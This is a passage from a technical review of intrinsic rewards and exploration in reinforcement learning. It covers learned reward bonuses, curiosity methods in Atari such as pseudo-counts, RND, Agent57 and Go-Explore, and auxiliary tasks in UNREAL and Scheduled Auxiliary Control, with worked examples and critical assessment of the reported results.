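The agent has two sets of parameters, θ for its policy and η for its intrinsic reward. The policy learns from the task reward plus λ times the intrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward, however, changes only in ways that should increase the task reward. The method calculates this with the chain rule:

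∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex · ∇_η θ′

Here J_ex is the expected task return and θ′ is the policy after its latest update. The first factor is how much a change in the updated policy would alter the task return, and the second is how much a change in the intrinsic reward would have changed that policy.

To see the order of the steps, suppose an agent chooses between two buttons, and only the left one gives a reward, which is always 1. The agent presses left with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, so this probability starts at 0.5. The learned bonus for pressing left, η, also starts at 0. Let λ = 0.5 and the policy's step size be 0.4.

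1. The agent presses left and receives 1 + 0.5η. The policy-gradient rule moves θ by 0.4 × 0.5 × (1 + 0.5η), where the first 0.5 is the slope of the log-probability at θ = 0. This gives θ′ = 0.2 + 0.1η, so with η = 0 the agent now presses left 55 percent of the time.
2. From the same formula, a small increase in η would have increased θ′ by a tenth as much.
3. At θ′ = 0.2, the chance of pressing left, and with it the expected task reward, rises by about 0.25 per unit of θ′.
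4. The product is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. It is positive, so the method raises the bonus for pressing left.

In a longer task, the bonus can go to an early action whose reward comes much later. The third step strictly requires a new episode with the updated policy, but to save data, the method reuses the old episode and corrects for how likely the new policy would have been to choose the same actions. It also considers only the next policy update, which favours bonuses that help soon.

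The designers fixed the learning algorithm, the weight λ, and the range of the bonus, from −1 to 1. On Atari games, the search could set the bonus for each action to any value in that range, based on the last four frames. Because it used only those frames, the bonus could not depend on how often the agent had visited a place.

Agents with the learned bonus beat the standard agent on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10 percent on nine of them. These results overstate the advantage, because for each game the researchers tried six values of λ and four of another setting and reported the best result, while the standard agent kept its default settings. They also chose games that the standard agent could already play well, so the experiment did not test very sparse rewards.

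The tests on simulated robots were fairer in this respect, because the researchers did not tune the learned bonus for each robot. They made the task reward sparser by giving it only every 20 steps. The learned bonus improved performance on four of the five robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. It also beat a fixed bonus for staying alive on four of the five, even though the researchers tuned that fixed bonus for each robot.

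They then trained the policy on the learned bonus alone, without the task reward. The results were similar on three robots, better on one and worse on one. The benefit therefore mostly didn't depend on combining two rewards, since a single reward did about as well, provided that the outer search had shaped it to serve the task. This kind of intrinsic reward is better described as a more useful version of the task reward than as a second aim.

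### Curiosity that stops, and a reward that anticipates change

A bonus that depends only on the last few frames can't direct the agent to places it hasn't been. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* removed that limit by giving the reward function a memory of the agent's whole lifetime, which began with a random policy and consisted of hundreds of episodes. The policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and the outer search adjusted the reward function over many lifetimes to maximize the total task reward collected in each. The researchers fixed the learning algorithm and the family of tasks, but they did not specify that the function should reward novelty or anything else in particular.

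In one task, an agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured places the agent hadn't visited until it found the goal, and then favoured going straight back to it. The researchers also tried two standard curiosity bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for outcomes the agent predicts badly. Both bonuses kept drawing agents away from the goal after the agents had found it.

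Curiosity therefore appeared without anyone designing it, which is some evidence that selection can produce it. But the search favoured curiosity only while there was something useful to find, and agents that explored for novelty's sake did worse here. A reward that ends when exploring stops being useful follows the value of information, or how much new knowledge can add to later task reward.

In another task, the rewards changed over time. A small grid held three objects, A, B and C. B was always worth −0.5. One of A and C was worth 1 and the other −1, and they swapped values every 250 episodes in a life of 1,000 episodes. An ordinary policy-gradient agent is slow to detect a swap, because by then it rarely tries the object that had been worth −1.

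A few episodes before the swap, the learned reward turned negative for going to the object that still earned task reward. The agent's choices became more random, and after the swap it soon found the object that had become valuable. It recovered faster than agents with the task reward alone or with a novelty bonus for rarely visited places.

This is close to what the claim predicts for shifting rewards, since the agent did better with a reward that briefly opposed the task. However, the swap came at the same points in every life, and the reward function had many lives to learn the timing. The agents that did worse started each life with no knowledge from earlier ones. The result shows that a reward can store knowledge about when the world will change, which is different from a lasting preference for variety. Swaps at irregular times would better test whether the search produces such a preference.

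The fairest comparison was with RL², which trains a network with memory over many lives on task reward alone. It had the same opportunity to learn from earlier lives, and it did better than the learned reward. But the learned reward still worked when the researchers reversed the agent's controls, added diagonal moves or switched it to Q-learning, while RL² did badly with reversed controls. The reward held knowledge about which places were worth reaching, rather than about how to move, as a policy does. So an outer search might have a reason to store knowledge in rewards, even for learners with good memories, if their bodies or learning methods keep changing.

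### Searching for the whole learning rule

The outer search can also choose the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes in the agent's network. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether such a search could replace basic ideas such as value functions. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a later system whose learned rule matched or beat leading hand-designed rules on several benchmarks, including games not used in the search.

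In this system, a second neural network calculates the errors that each agent learns to reduce. The designers set the training games and the measure of performance. They also had each agent make some extra predictions, but didn't specify what these should be about or how they should be used. A search determined both by using gradients to adjust the second network, based on how well a large population of agents performed.

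The extra predictions came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and about how random the agent's own choices would soon be. They look more like auxiliary tasks that the search produced than separate drives. Predicting a large reward helps the agent get it, and an agent can predict its own randomness without a drive to increase or reduce it. A learning rule could still contain a hidden preference for exploring, which its agents' behavior might reveal.

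Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested Disco103, the version of the rule that came from the largest set of games, on Deep Sea, the grid in which an agent reaches the main reward only by moving right at every step. Disco103 solved it in most runs up to a depth of 12, the same limit as two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN. In a separate experiment at that depth, Disco103 found the reward in 11 of 15 runs of 12,000 episodes, while A2C found it in all 15. An agent choosing at random needs about 4,096 episodes on average, so it would find the reward in roughly 14 of 15 runs of that length. An agent with a strong drive to reach new places should do much better than chance here, and Disco103 showed no sign of such a drive.

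Luo also reversed the controls of a simple ball-catching game during training. Disco103 led DQN by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change, but largely because it had less outdated data, as with the forgetting method of Störck and colleagues. DQN was learning from a larger store of old experience. When Luo gave both the same storage capacity, Disco103 trailed by 0.090, and when Luo cleared the store at the moment of the change, the deficit grew to 0.315. These were small tasks, and a rule found by searching over worlds full of hidden rewards might explore more.

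Researchers also use language models to write candidate learning rules as code. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) kept the agent's network, optimizer and training loop fixed and let the language model rewrite the rest. They banned familiar techniques such as temporal-difference learning to force it to find something new. After ten generations and some tuning, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms. They selected rules only by their average score on five tasks, which doesn't show whether a rule works by giving the agent something else to pursue.

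*RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median improvement of 39.8 percent over SAC, a standard algorithm, on 17 tasks. The gains varied widely. On one robot-pushing task, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, but the spread between runs was as large as the new average. SAC adds a bonus for random action to the task reward, so beating it does not show that an agent needs more than the task reward.

Other groups have language models write the reward and keep the learning rule unchanged. *R^2E* (2026) traces this approach to Eureka, a system that repeatedly writes rewards, trains agents on them and uses the results to revise the rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robots that move among people. Its designers supply a task description, success measures and a simple starting reward, and the language model then rewrites the reward as Python code based on how well each candidate performed.

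A search in which a language model proposes rewards can add or delete terms, unlike the search in Capture the Flag. But if the final reward has several terms, they may come from the starting reward or from the many hand-written rewards in the model's training data. Better evidence that several terms help would come from a search that started with the task reward alone, proposed additions and deletions at random, and kept a term only if it raised the score.

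## Curiosity bonuses in Atari games with sparse rewards

The best-known successes of intrinsic reward come from Atari games in which points are rare, especially *Montezuma's Revenge*. Between 2016 and 2020, the best scores in this game rose from a few thousand points to above the human world record, and curiosity bonuses produced much of the early progress. The designers wrote these bonuses themselves instead of using a search to find them, so the value of the evidence depends on which agent they compared with the curious one and whether the bonus still mattered at the end of training.

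### Why random play fails

Ordinary agents explore by occasionally taking a random action, a rule called ε-greedy, as the agents in the boxes experiment did. This is often enough in games with frequent points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the first points come from a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to use ladders, make precise jumps and get past a moving skull, and the player loses a life after one mistake. Random movements mostly cancel out, so the agent stays near its starting point until it dies.

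Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, report that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At those rates, an agent would find the key one or two hundred times in 50 million steps and leave the room perhaps 20 times. Later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

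In 2016, most published agents still averaged close to zero points. Stronger learners later reached about 2,500 reliably without a special exploration method, so 2,500 is a fairer baseline than zero for judging a bonus.

### Pseudo-counts

The simplest novelty bonus is proportional to 1/√N(x), where N(x) is the number of times the agent has visited state x. In Atari games, however, the state is a screen image, and exactly the same image rarely appears twice. Nearly every image therefore has a count of zero, and the bonus can't distinguish a new room from a familiar one in which an enemy has moved slightly.

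Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate called a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which gives each image a probability based on the images it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of image x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen x once more. If the model simply counted, these would be

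ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1),

where N̂ is the pseudo-count of x and n̂ is the total for all images. Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model gives an image a probability of 0.01. If one more viewing raises this to 0.02, the pseudo-count is 0.98, so the agent treats the image as one it has seen about once. If the probability rises only to 0.0109, the pseudo-count is about 11. This can happen even if this exact image has never appeared before, because the model has already learned from similar images.

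The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which gives 0.5 for something new, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. With it, the agent learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. One run consistently scored 6,600 points.

Bellemare and colleagues also tested optimistic starting values, which had explained part of the advantage in the foraging worlds. Optimistic values helped in *Freeway*, a game about crossing a road, but did about as well as no bonus in the other four games. In large games, then, high initial expectations don't fully explain the benefit of a novelty bonus.

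### Rewarding failed predictions

Another way to detect novelty is to have the agent predict what happens next and reward it when it is wrong. Predicting every pixel works badly, because an agent watching leaves in the wind would keep earning reward for motion it can't predict. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) therefore had the agent predict learned features of the next state, where φ(s) denotes the features of state s.

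One network learns the features by looking at two consecutive states and working out which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with this, so the network has no reason to represent them. A second network takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The bonus is its squared error, multiplied by a scaling factor η:

r_int = (η/2)‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖².

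Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity bonus in *Super Mario Bros.* and a maze built from the game *Doom*, rather than in Atari games. In the maze, the agent received a task reward only for reaching one particular object. When it started 270 steps away, the agent always reached the object with the bonus and never without it. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus succeeded in two-thirds of its runs. When the bonus was replaced with random numbers, no agent reached the object. The improvement therefore came from what the bonus measured, not just from adding a second reward term.

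In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues went further and removed the task reward altogether. On 48 Atari games, agents that learned only from prediction error in these features outscored random agents in 75 percent of the games. They even learned to avoid dying, although the researchers had removed the signal that a game was over, because death returned them to the opening scene, which they could already predict well. Staying alive let the agents see new things, so it didn't need a separate reward.

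This is limited evidence that curiosity serves other goals because, as Burda and colleagues suggest, people design games so that players who keep finding new scenes usually score well. Even so, in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random play. An environment that nobody designed for exploration may reward it less often.

### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on random events, a well-known weakness. Suppose an agent predicts the toss of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss, no matter how many it has seen. If this error is its reward, the agent can keep tossing the coin forever. The usual example of this problem is a television showing random noise.

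*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, agents with the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they learned far more slowly, although some still reached the goal after long training.

Learned features are only a partial defence. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40 percent of the agent's view with random noise, it still reached the goal, because the noise had nothing to do with its actions. A remote control defeats this defence because the agent's own action now causes the random change. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to the first curiosity rewards of 1991. The earliest remedy was to reward the agent for reducing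 its prediction error instead of for the error itself. With the coin, the error stops falling, so the reward ends. But measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation in large networks.

The dark room in the experiments of Sorg and colleagues posed the same problem on a small scale. There, the search over reward functions penalized unpredictability heavily. In the Atari work, the designers had decided in advance to reward unpredictability, so they had to look for a measure of novelty that randomness wouldn't inflate.

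### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, gives the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in the answer. A network f with random, fixed weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the remaining error:

r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The numbers have no meaning, but the second network gets better at reproducing them for observations like those it has trained on. Its error is therefore small in familiar rooms and large in new ones. If a coin lands heads, the agent has to predict only f's output for a picture of heads, which it can learn to do perfectly.

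*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* compared three agents that used the same basic learning algorithm, PPO. One had no bonus, one had a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, and one had RND. These are their average final scores:

| Game | No bonus | Next-observation error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
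| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

RND was far better than no bonus in three of the six games and made little difference in the others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the other bonus was worse than none, and the agent using it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The test version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next, and this randomness attracted it as a noisy television would.

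Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the RND bonus alone. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21 of the 24. They also scored points, because a player has to collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and both earn points. But once picking up objects became routine, the bonus gave them no reason to keep doing it, so their scores went up and down.

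The agent with both rewards often found 22 rooms but rarely finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has only four keys for six doors. Each key works once, and opening an easier door earns points immediately. To finish, the agent has to leave two of the easier doors closed and save the keys for the last room. The bonus wasn't large enough to make this worthwhile. It was good at getting the agent to investigate nearby objects, but not at getting it to plan ahead.

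Some of the agents' behaviour did look as if it came from a separate drive. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments still earn a bonus because they are hard to survive and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An agent pursuing two rewards would be expected to behave this way when it can no longer increase one of them. But the agent was still receiving the bonus, so this doesn't show that the behaviour would continue without the bonus.

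### The same learner with different bonuses

Researchers often introduced new bonuses alongside new learning algorithms and longer training, which made it hard to tell how much the bonus itself contributed. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared pseudo-counts, Pathak's curiosity bonus and RND with plain ε-greedy exploration. They trained every agent with the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and kept those settings for the other games.

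In *Montezuma's Revenge*, ε-greedy exploration did poorly, while the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often did better. But the newer bonuses did not improve on pseudo-counts from 2016, which reached about 5,000. In the other games known for hard exploration, no bonus showed a clear advantage over ε-greedy, and in *Gravitar* ε-greedy outscored them by a wide margin.

In the remaining comparison, which used easier games, pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy exploration on every game except *Seaquest*. RND and Pathak's bonus usually matched ε-greedy but did not beat it. An extra reward can therefore lower scores when the agent doesn't need help finding points.

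Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were considered hard because an older, weaker learner failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. Some of the progress credited to bonuses may have come from better learning algorithms. This fits the rival view that bonuses make up for a learner's weaknesses, though not perfectly. *Montezuma's Revenge* still needed a bonus with the stronger learner, and every agent remained far below human players on most of the hard games.

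The benchmark also disadvantaged RND more than the others. The original RND agents trained on nearly two billion frames, about ten times as many as in the benchmark. They also used techniques that the benchmark left out, such as counting novelty the agent would find after the current game ended. And a bonus weight that suits *Montezuma's Revenge* may be too high for other games. The results are good evidence that no single fixed bonus helps across games, but weaker evidence about how well a carefully adjusted bonus could work with long training.

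### Never Give Up and Agent57

If the right amount of curiosity differs between games, one solution is to train agents with many different amounts. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) did this within a single network in *Never Give Up*. They started from a problem with fading bonuses. Once a room is familiar, the agent has no reason to go back, even if the room leads somewhere unexplored.

Their bonus mostly depends on novelty within the current game. The agent keeps a memory of what it has seen since the game began and clears it before the next one. The bonus is

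r_int = (1/√n) × min(max(α, 1), 5),

where n is an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar in this game, and α is a measure of lifelong novelty based on RND. As the agent gains experience, α stops increasing the bonus, but the first factor starts afresh with every game. This bonus therefore never disappears.

An agent with a permanent bonus would never optimize the score alone. The network therefore learned 32 policies, each trained on the reward r_ext + βr_int with a different weight β between 0 and 0.3. The reported scores came from the policy with β = 0. The other policies collected experience and helped train the shared network, much as auxiliary tasks do.

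*Pong* illustrates why this separation was useful. The best possible score is 21, and the underlying learner reached 20.9 without a bonus. A single policy with a permanent bonus scored −9.4. With the family of 32, the policy that pursued only points scored 19.6. But the separation wasn't complete, and in *Breakout* and *Beam Rider* the policy that pursued only points still did worse than the learner without a bonus.

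*Montezuma's Revenge* was an exception in the other direction, because the most curious policy scored higher than the one trained only on points, even after long training. Scores above about 16,000 require reaching the second level through a long series of moves that earn no points. Badia and colleagues explain that the score-only policy had trouble learning which of those moves led to the later points, so the curious policy's advantage again involved a weakness in the learner.

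Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, then added a controller that picks one of the 32 policies before each game. It favours policies that have recently earned high game scores, but sometimes tries others. They also used separate networks to estimate the value of points and the value of novelty, because the two can require very different behaviour. In one test, the agent had to find a coin in an empty room, and the game ended when it did. The score-only policy learned to go straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty was to avoid the coin and visit every other square.

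The controller is a small outer search over reward functions. Unlike the search in Capture the Flag, it can set the weight of the extra reward to zero. In *Gravitar*, *Beam Rider* and two other games, it mostly selected policies with a high curiosity bonus at first, then shifted towards policies that focused on points. In *Hero*, it generally selected a high bonus weight throughout.

The controller, which selected policies by score, usually favoured curious ones for a while and in one game, *Hero*, favoured them permanently. But each bonus weight was paired with a fixed discount factor, and the curious policies discounted distant rewards more heavily. The controller may have favoured them in *Hero* for their shorter horizon rather than their curiosity. Varying the two settings independently would show which one explains the selection.

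Agent57 was the first reinforcement-learning agent to score above the standard human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark. Never Give Up had done so in 51. Badia and colleagues also added the controller to R2D2, the learner underneath both agents, and let the controller choose only the discount factor. Without a curiosity bonus, that agent beat the baseline in 54 games. The last game in which Agent57 beat the baseline was *Skiing*, which took 78 billion frames and depended on giving distant rewards more weight. Curiosity was one of several things that helped Agent57 succeed across all the games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built on the same bonus, family of policies and controller.

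### Go-Explore

The largest scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* came from *Go-Explore*, a method with no curiosity reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), who developed it, argued that agents with bonuses fail for two reasons. One, which they call detachment, occurs because most bonuses run out. Suppose an agent explores half of a maze to the west, then wanders into a maze to the east and explores all of it. It has already used up the bonus along the route to the unexplored half of the western maze, so no bonus leads it back.

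The other reason, derailment, is that agents explore by adding random actions even while returning to a promising place. If the way back takes 100 precise steps and each has a 5 percent chance of a ruinous random action, the agent arrives in only 0.6 percent of attempts.

Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing the places it has reached:

1. It shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image and treats all screens with the same tiny image as one place, called a cell.
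2. It chooses a cell from its archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as cells it has rarely visited.
3. It restores the game to the state it saved there.
4. It takes random actions from that point, and saves any new cells or better routes to old ones.
5. When it has found high-scoring routes, it trains a network to reproduce them in a version of the game with random disturbances.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports later, fuller tests, in which the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against a previous best of 11,618 under the same rules. When the researchers defined cells by facts such as the player's room, position and keys, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

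Another experiment compared Go-Explore directly with a novelty bonus. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, and earned a reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore soon found ways to do this for every shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus calculated from the same cells never earned the reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used for exploration. Both methods had the same information about which places were new, so Go-Explore's advantage came from remembering those places and returning to them.

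Go-Explore still seeks novelty, because its second step favours cells it has rarely visited. But this preference is in the program that collects the data, while the final network learns to score points by following the best routes and never receives a reward for novelty. A system can therefore explore very thoroughly without giving its final agent a second aim. The version that set these records had to save and restore the game's state, which an animal or a physical robot can't do with its surroundings. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that instead uses a trained policy to return to saved places.

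### Which bonuses fade

Whether a bonus leaves the final agent with anything extra to pursue depends partly on what happens to it as experience grows:

| Bonus | What happens with experience |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-count | Shrinks towards zero as the agent revisits similar states |
| Error in predicting the next observation | Shrinks where events are predictable, but remains where they are random |
| RND | Shrinks for familiar kinds of observation |
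| Never Give Up | Starts afresh in every game |
| Information gain | Shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment |

The bonus in the last row measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that bonuses of this kind converge to zero. For example, the agent gets no bonus for watching a noisy television once it knows that the pictures are random. Caron et al. also warn that a bonus that persists may leave the trained policy worse at its task.

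Once a bonus has faded, further training rewards the agent only for the task. A policy that still took detours to explore would lose points, and training would tend to correct it. Most of these successes therefore show that curiosity is useful while an agent still has much to discover, but they are poor evidence that selection favours lasting curiosity.

In practice, the fading may be incomplete. The RND agents divided their bonus by a running measure of its size, which can offset part of the decline, and they were still playing with skulls late in training. A bonus can also run out too early. One of Pathak's agents learned *Super Mario Bros.* from curiosity alone and then continued training on a harder level. It reached an obstacle it could not pass, soon became familiar with everything before that point, and received almost no reward. Without a task reward to maintain the skills it had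 learned, its behaviour deteriorated, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98.

Beating an average human player at these games has not been an open problem since Agent57 and Go-Explore. Researchers working on sparse rewards still use bonuses, but they now focus more on making them disappear at the right time. Caron and colleagues' method, for example, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan several steps ahead towards both task reward and information. In their tests on tasks with sparse rewards or pure exploration, it did substantially better than the other methods.

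## Auxiliary tasks in UNREAL and Scheduled Auxiliary Control

Unlike a curiosity bonus, an auxiliary task gives the network something else to learn without changing the reward that the policy maximizes. Researchers use "auxiliary task" for two methods, and DeepMind built a well-known example of each. In the first, used in UNREAL (2016), the side task affects only how the network represents what it sees. In the second, used in Scheduled Auxiliary Control (2018), the agent spends part of its training pursuing the side task.

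### Four hundred side rewards and one acting policy

UNREAL is the agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. It adds three tasks to A3C, a standard algorithm that trains a policy and a value function on the task reward. The agent stores its last 2,000 steps, and the network practises the extra tasks on this stored experience:

- In pixel control, a 20×20 grid covers most of the screen. The reward for each cell is the amount by which its pixels have just changed, and the network learns which actions would change each cell most.
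- In reward prediction, the network sees three consecutive frames and guesses whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- In value replay, the network practises its ordinary value estimates again on old sequences.

Pixel control alone gives UNREAL 400 auxiliary rewards, each with its own policy. But according to the conference slides for *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, the agent always acts with its A3C policy, whose only reward is the task reward. If a pixel-control policy controlled the agent, it would probably spin the camera or keep it pointed at one of the flickering walls.

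The side tasks influence the acting policy through the layers they share with it. Training reduces one combined error,

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ L_c + λ_RP L_RP,

where the last three terms are the errors in value replay, in pixel control (added up over the cells c) and in reward prediction, and each λ is a weight. Even while the agent finds no reward, the pixel-control error teaches the shared layers how the agent's actions change the view.

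Because the auxiliary tasks don't choose the agent's actions, UNREAL can also train its reward predictor on a biased sample. Rewards are rare, so a predictor could do well by always guessing zero. UNREAL therefore picks the training examples so that half of them end in a reward. A value function trained on such a sample would greatly overestimate how often rewards come. The reward predictor is used only to shape the shared layers, so its overestimate doesn't distort the policy.

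### What the three tasks added

The main tests were on Labyrinth, a set of 13 first-person levels in which the agent gathers fruit, finds its way through mazes or plays laser tag. A3C averaged 54 percent of an expert human's score and UNREAL averaged 87 percent. The medians were 45 and 92 percent. UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to match A3C's best performance. On 57 Atari games, UNREAL averaged 880 percent of the human score with a median of 250 percent, so a minority of games with very high scores pulled up the mean. These figures come from the best three of many runs with different settings, but A3C had the same advantage.

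Each of the three auxiliary tasks improved on A3C in Labyrinth, and combining them helped more. Only pixel control gives the network a goal unrelated to the main task. Reward prediction and value replay train the network further on the main task's reward, using stored experience that plain A3C discards. An agent with no side goals could therefore have achieved some of the improvement.

A comparison on three mazes better isolates the effect of the side task. The researchers retuned every agent and found that learning to control pixel changes worked best, followed by learning to predict them. Learning to reconstruct the image sped up early progress but left final scores below those of plain A3C. They suspect that reconstruction led the network to learn mostly about scenery, since rewarding objects are rarely in view. To explain why control helps more, they imagine a baby that tries to see as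 much red as possible. It has to learn to bring objects closer, move around and cry for its parents, skills that are also useful for other goals.

### Side rewards that take turns driving a robot

In *Learning by Playing*, Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) let the side policies control the agent. The main task was for a simulated robot arm to stack one block on another. The arm received a reward only while the upper block rested on the lower one without touching the robot or the ground. Random movements of the arm's nine joints almost never produce a stack.

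Scheduled Auxiliary Control added 13 simple rewards to the one for stacking. Some rewarded touching something, touching nothing or moving a block, and others rewarded placing one block near, above or to the left of the other. Each reward, including the one for stacking, had its own policy. In each 18-second episode, a scheduler chose one policy to control the arm for the first half and one for the second.

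Every policy learned from everything the arm did. If the policy for moving a block happened to leave it on top of the other block, the stacking policy could learn from that success. The side policies also helped each other, because an arm that has just moved a block can more easily learn to lift it.

One version of the scheduler picked policies at random. The other kept track of how much *stacking* reward had followed each choice, averaged over the last 50 episodes, and picked policy i with probability

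P(i) = exp(Qᵢ/η) / Σⱼ exp(Qⱼ/η),

where Qᵢ is that average and η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best option. Suppose there are only two policies, with averages of 20 and 5, and η is 10. The scheduler picks the first with probability e² / (e² + e^0.5), or about 82 percent. Before the arm has ever stacked anything, all the averages are zero and the choice is random. The scheduler never counts success at a side task for its own sake.

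The arm learned to stack reliably with either scheduler. The random scheduler needed around 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or 900 hours of robot time in total. The learned scheduler was faster. DDPG, a standard algorithm, was trained with only the stacking reward and never learned the task.

In the most informative comparison, the agent kept all the side tasks and shared layers, but only the stacking policy chose actions, which makes the method close to UNREAL. The arm had occasional early successes but learned to stack late, more slowly and much less reliably than with the full method. Since the learning algorithm was otherwise the same, the difference shows what the side policies contributed by choosing actions. The side tasks' contribution through the shared layers is harder to isolate, because DDPG not only lacks side tasks but also uses a different learning algorithm.

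In a harder test, the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside. It succeeded only with the learned scheduler. With the random one, it got no further than putting in one block. Riedmiller and colleagues also trained a real arm, which learned to lift a block after about 10 hours and then succeeded in all of roughly 50 trials.

The designers gave the agent a lot of help. One auxiliary reward was for having one block above and close to the other, which is true of every finished stack and also of a block held just over its target. In the box test, opening the lid and inserting each block were separate tasks with their own rewards. On the real arm, the reward for lifting rose gradually with the block's height, so it wasn't sparse. These experiments show that well-chosen auxiliary tasks can replace luck, but not that an arbitrary set of tasks would.

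Later robot work confirms how much the choice of side tasks matters. In *Reinforcement Learning via Auxiliary Task Distillation* (2024), a robot learned to rearrange objects, some of them inside a fridge, with the help of side tasks such as picking things up. Without the picking task, it never succeeded. Opening the fridge was the easiest side task, and including it mainly reduced practice on the main task.

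### Shaping a representation and shaping behaviour

The two methods, and the comparison between them, differ from a permanent curiosity bonus in where the side objective has its effect:

| Method | Side objective trains shared layers | Side objective chooses actions in training | Side objective is in the final task policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNREAL | Yes | No | No |
| Robot arm, only the stacking policy drives | Yes | No | No |
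| Scheduled Auxiliary Control | Yes | Yes, in turns | No |
| Single policy with a permanent novelty bonus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

During training, the robot arm under Scheduled Auxiliary Control behaves like an agent with several aims, touching a block, pushing it around and sometimes avoiding it. But the policy that stacks blocks is trained only on the stacking reward, and it can run without the other policies. Never Give Up used a similar division in Atari games, where policies rewarded for exploring gathered experience for one trained only on the game score.

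This is good evidence that acting as if it had several aims can help a learner find a sparse reward. It only weakly supports the idea that selection would keep those aims, because the scheduler rates each one only by the task reward that follows it. Riedmiller and colleagues think the learned scheduler did better at stacking a banana-shaped object because it spent more time on the stacking itself.

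However, a side task may affect behaviour without ever choosing an action. The arm sometimes stacked blocks even when the side policies never controlled it, and Riedmiller and colleagues suggest that the shared layers had biased the stacking policy towards touching and lifting. One could check for a lasting effect by training arms with and without side tasks, then giving them a job in which touching blocks is useless and comparing how often each arm touches them.

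### Why meaningless predictions can help

The usual explanation for the success of auxiliary tasks is that they keep the network's representation useful when rewards are scarce. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how this could happen. In their model, the value of a state is a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers the network computes to describe it. If there is no reward, every correct value is zero. The network can easily predict zero everywhere by shrinking the features until they no longer distinguish states.

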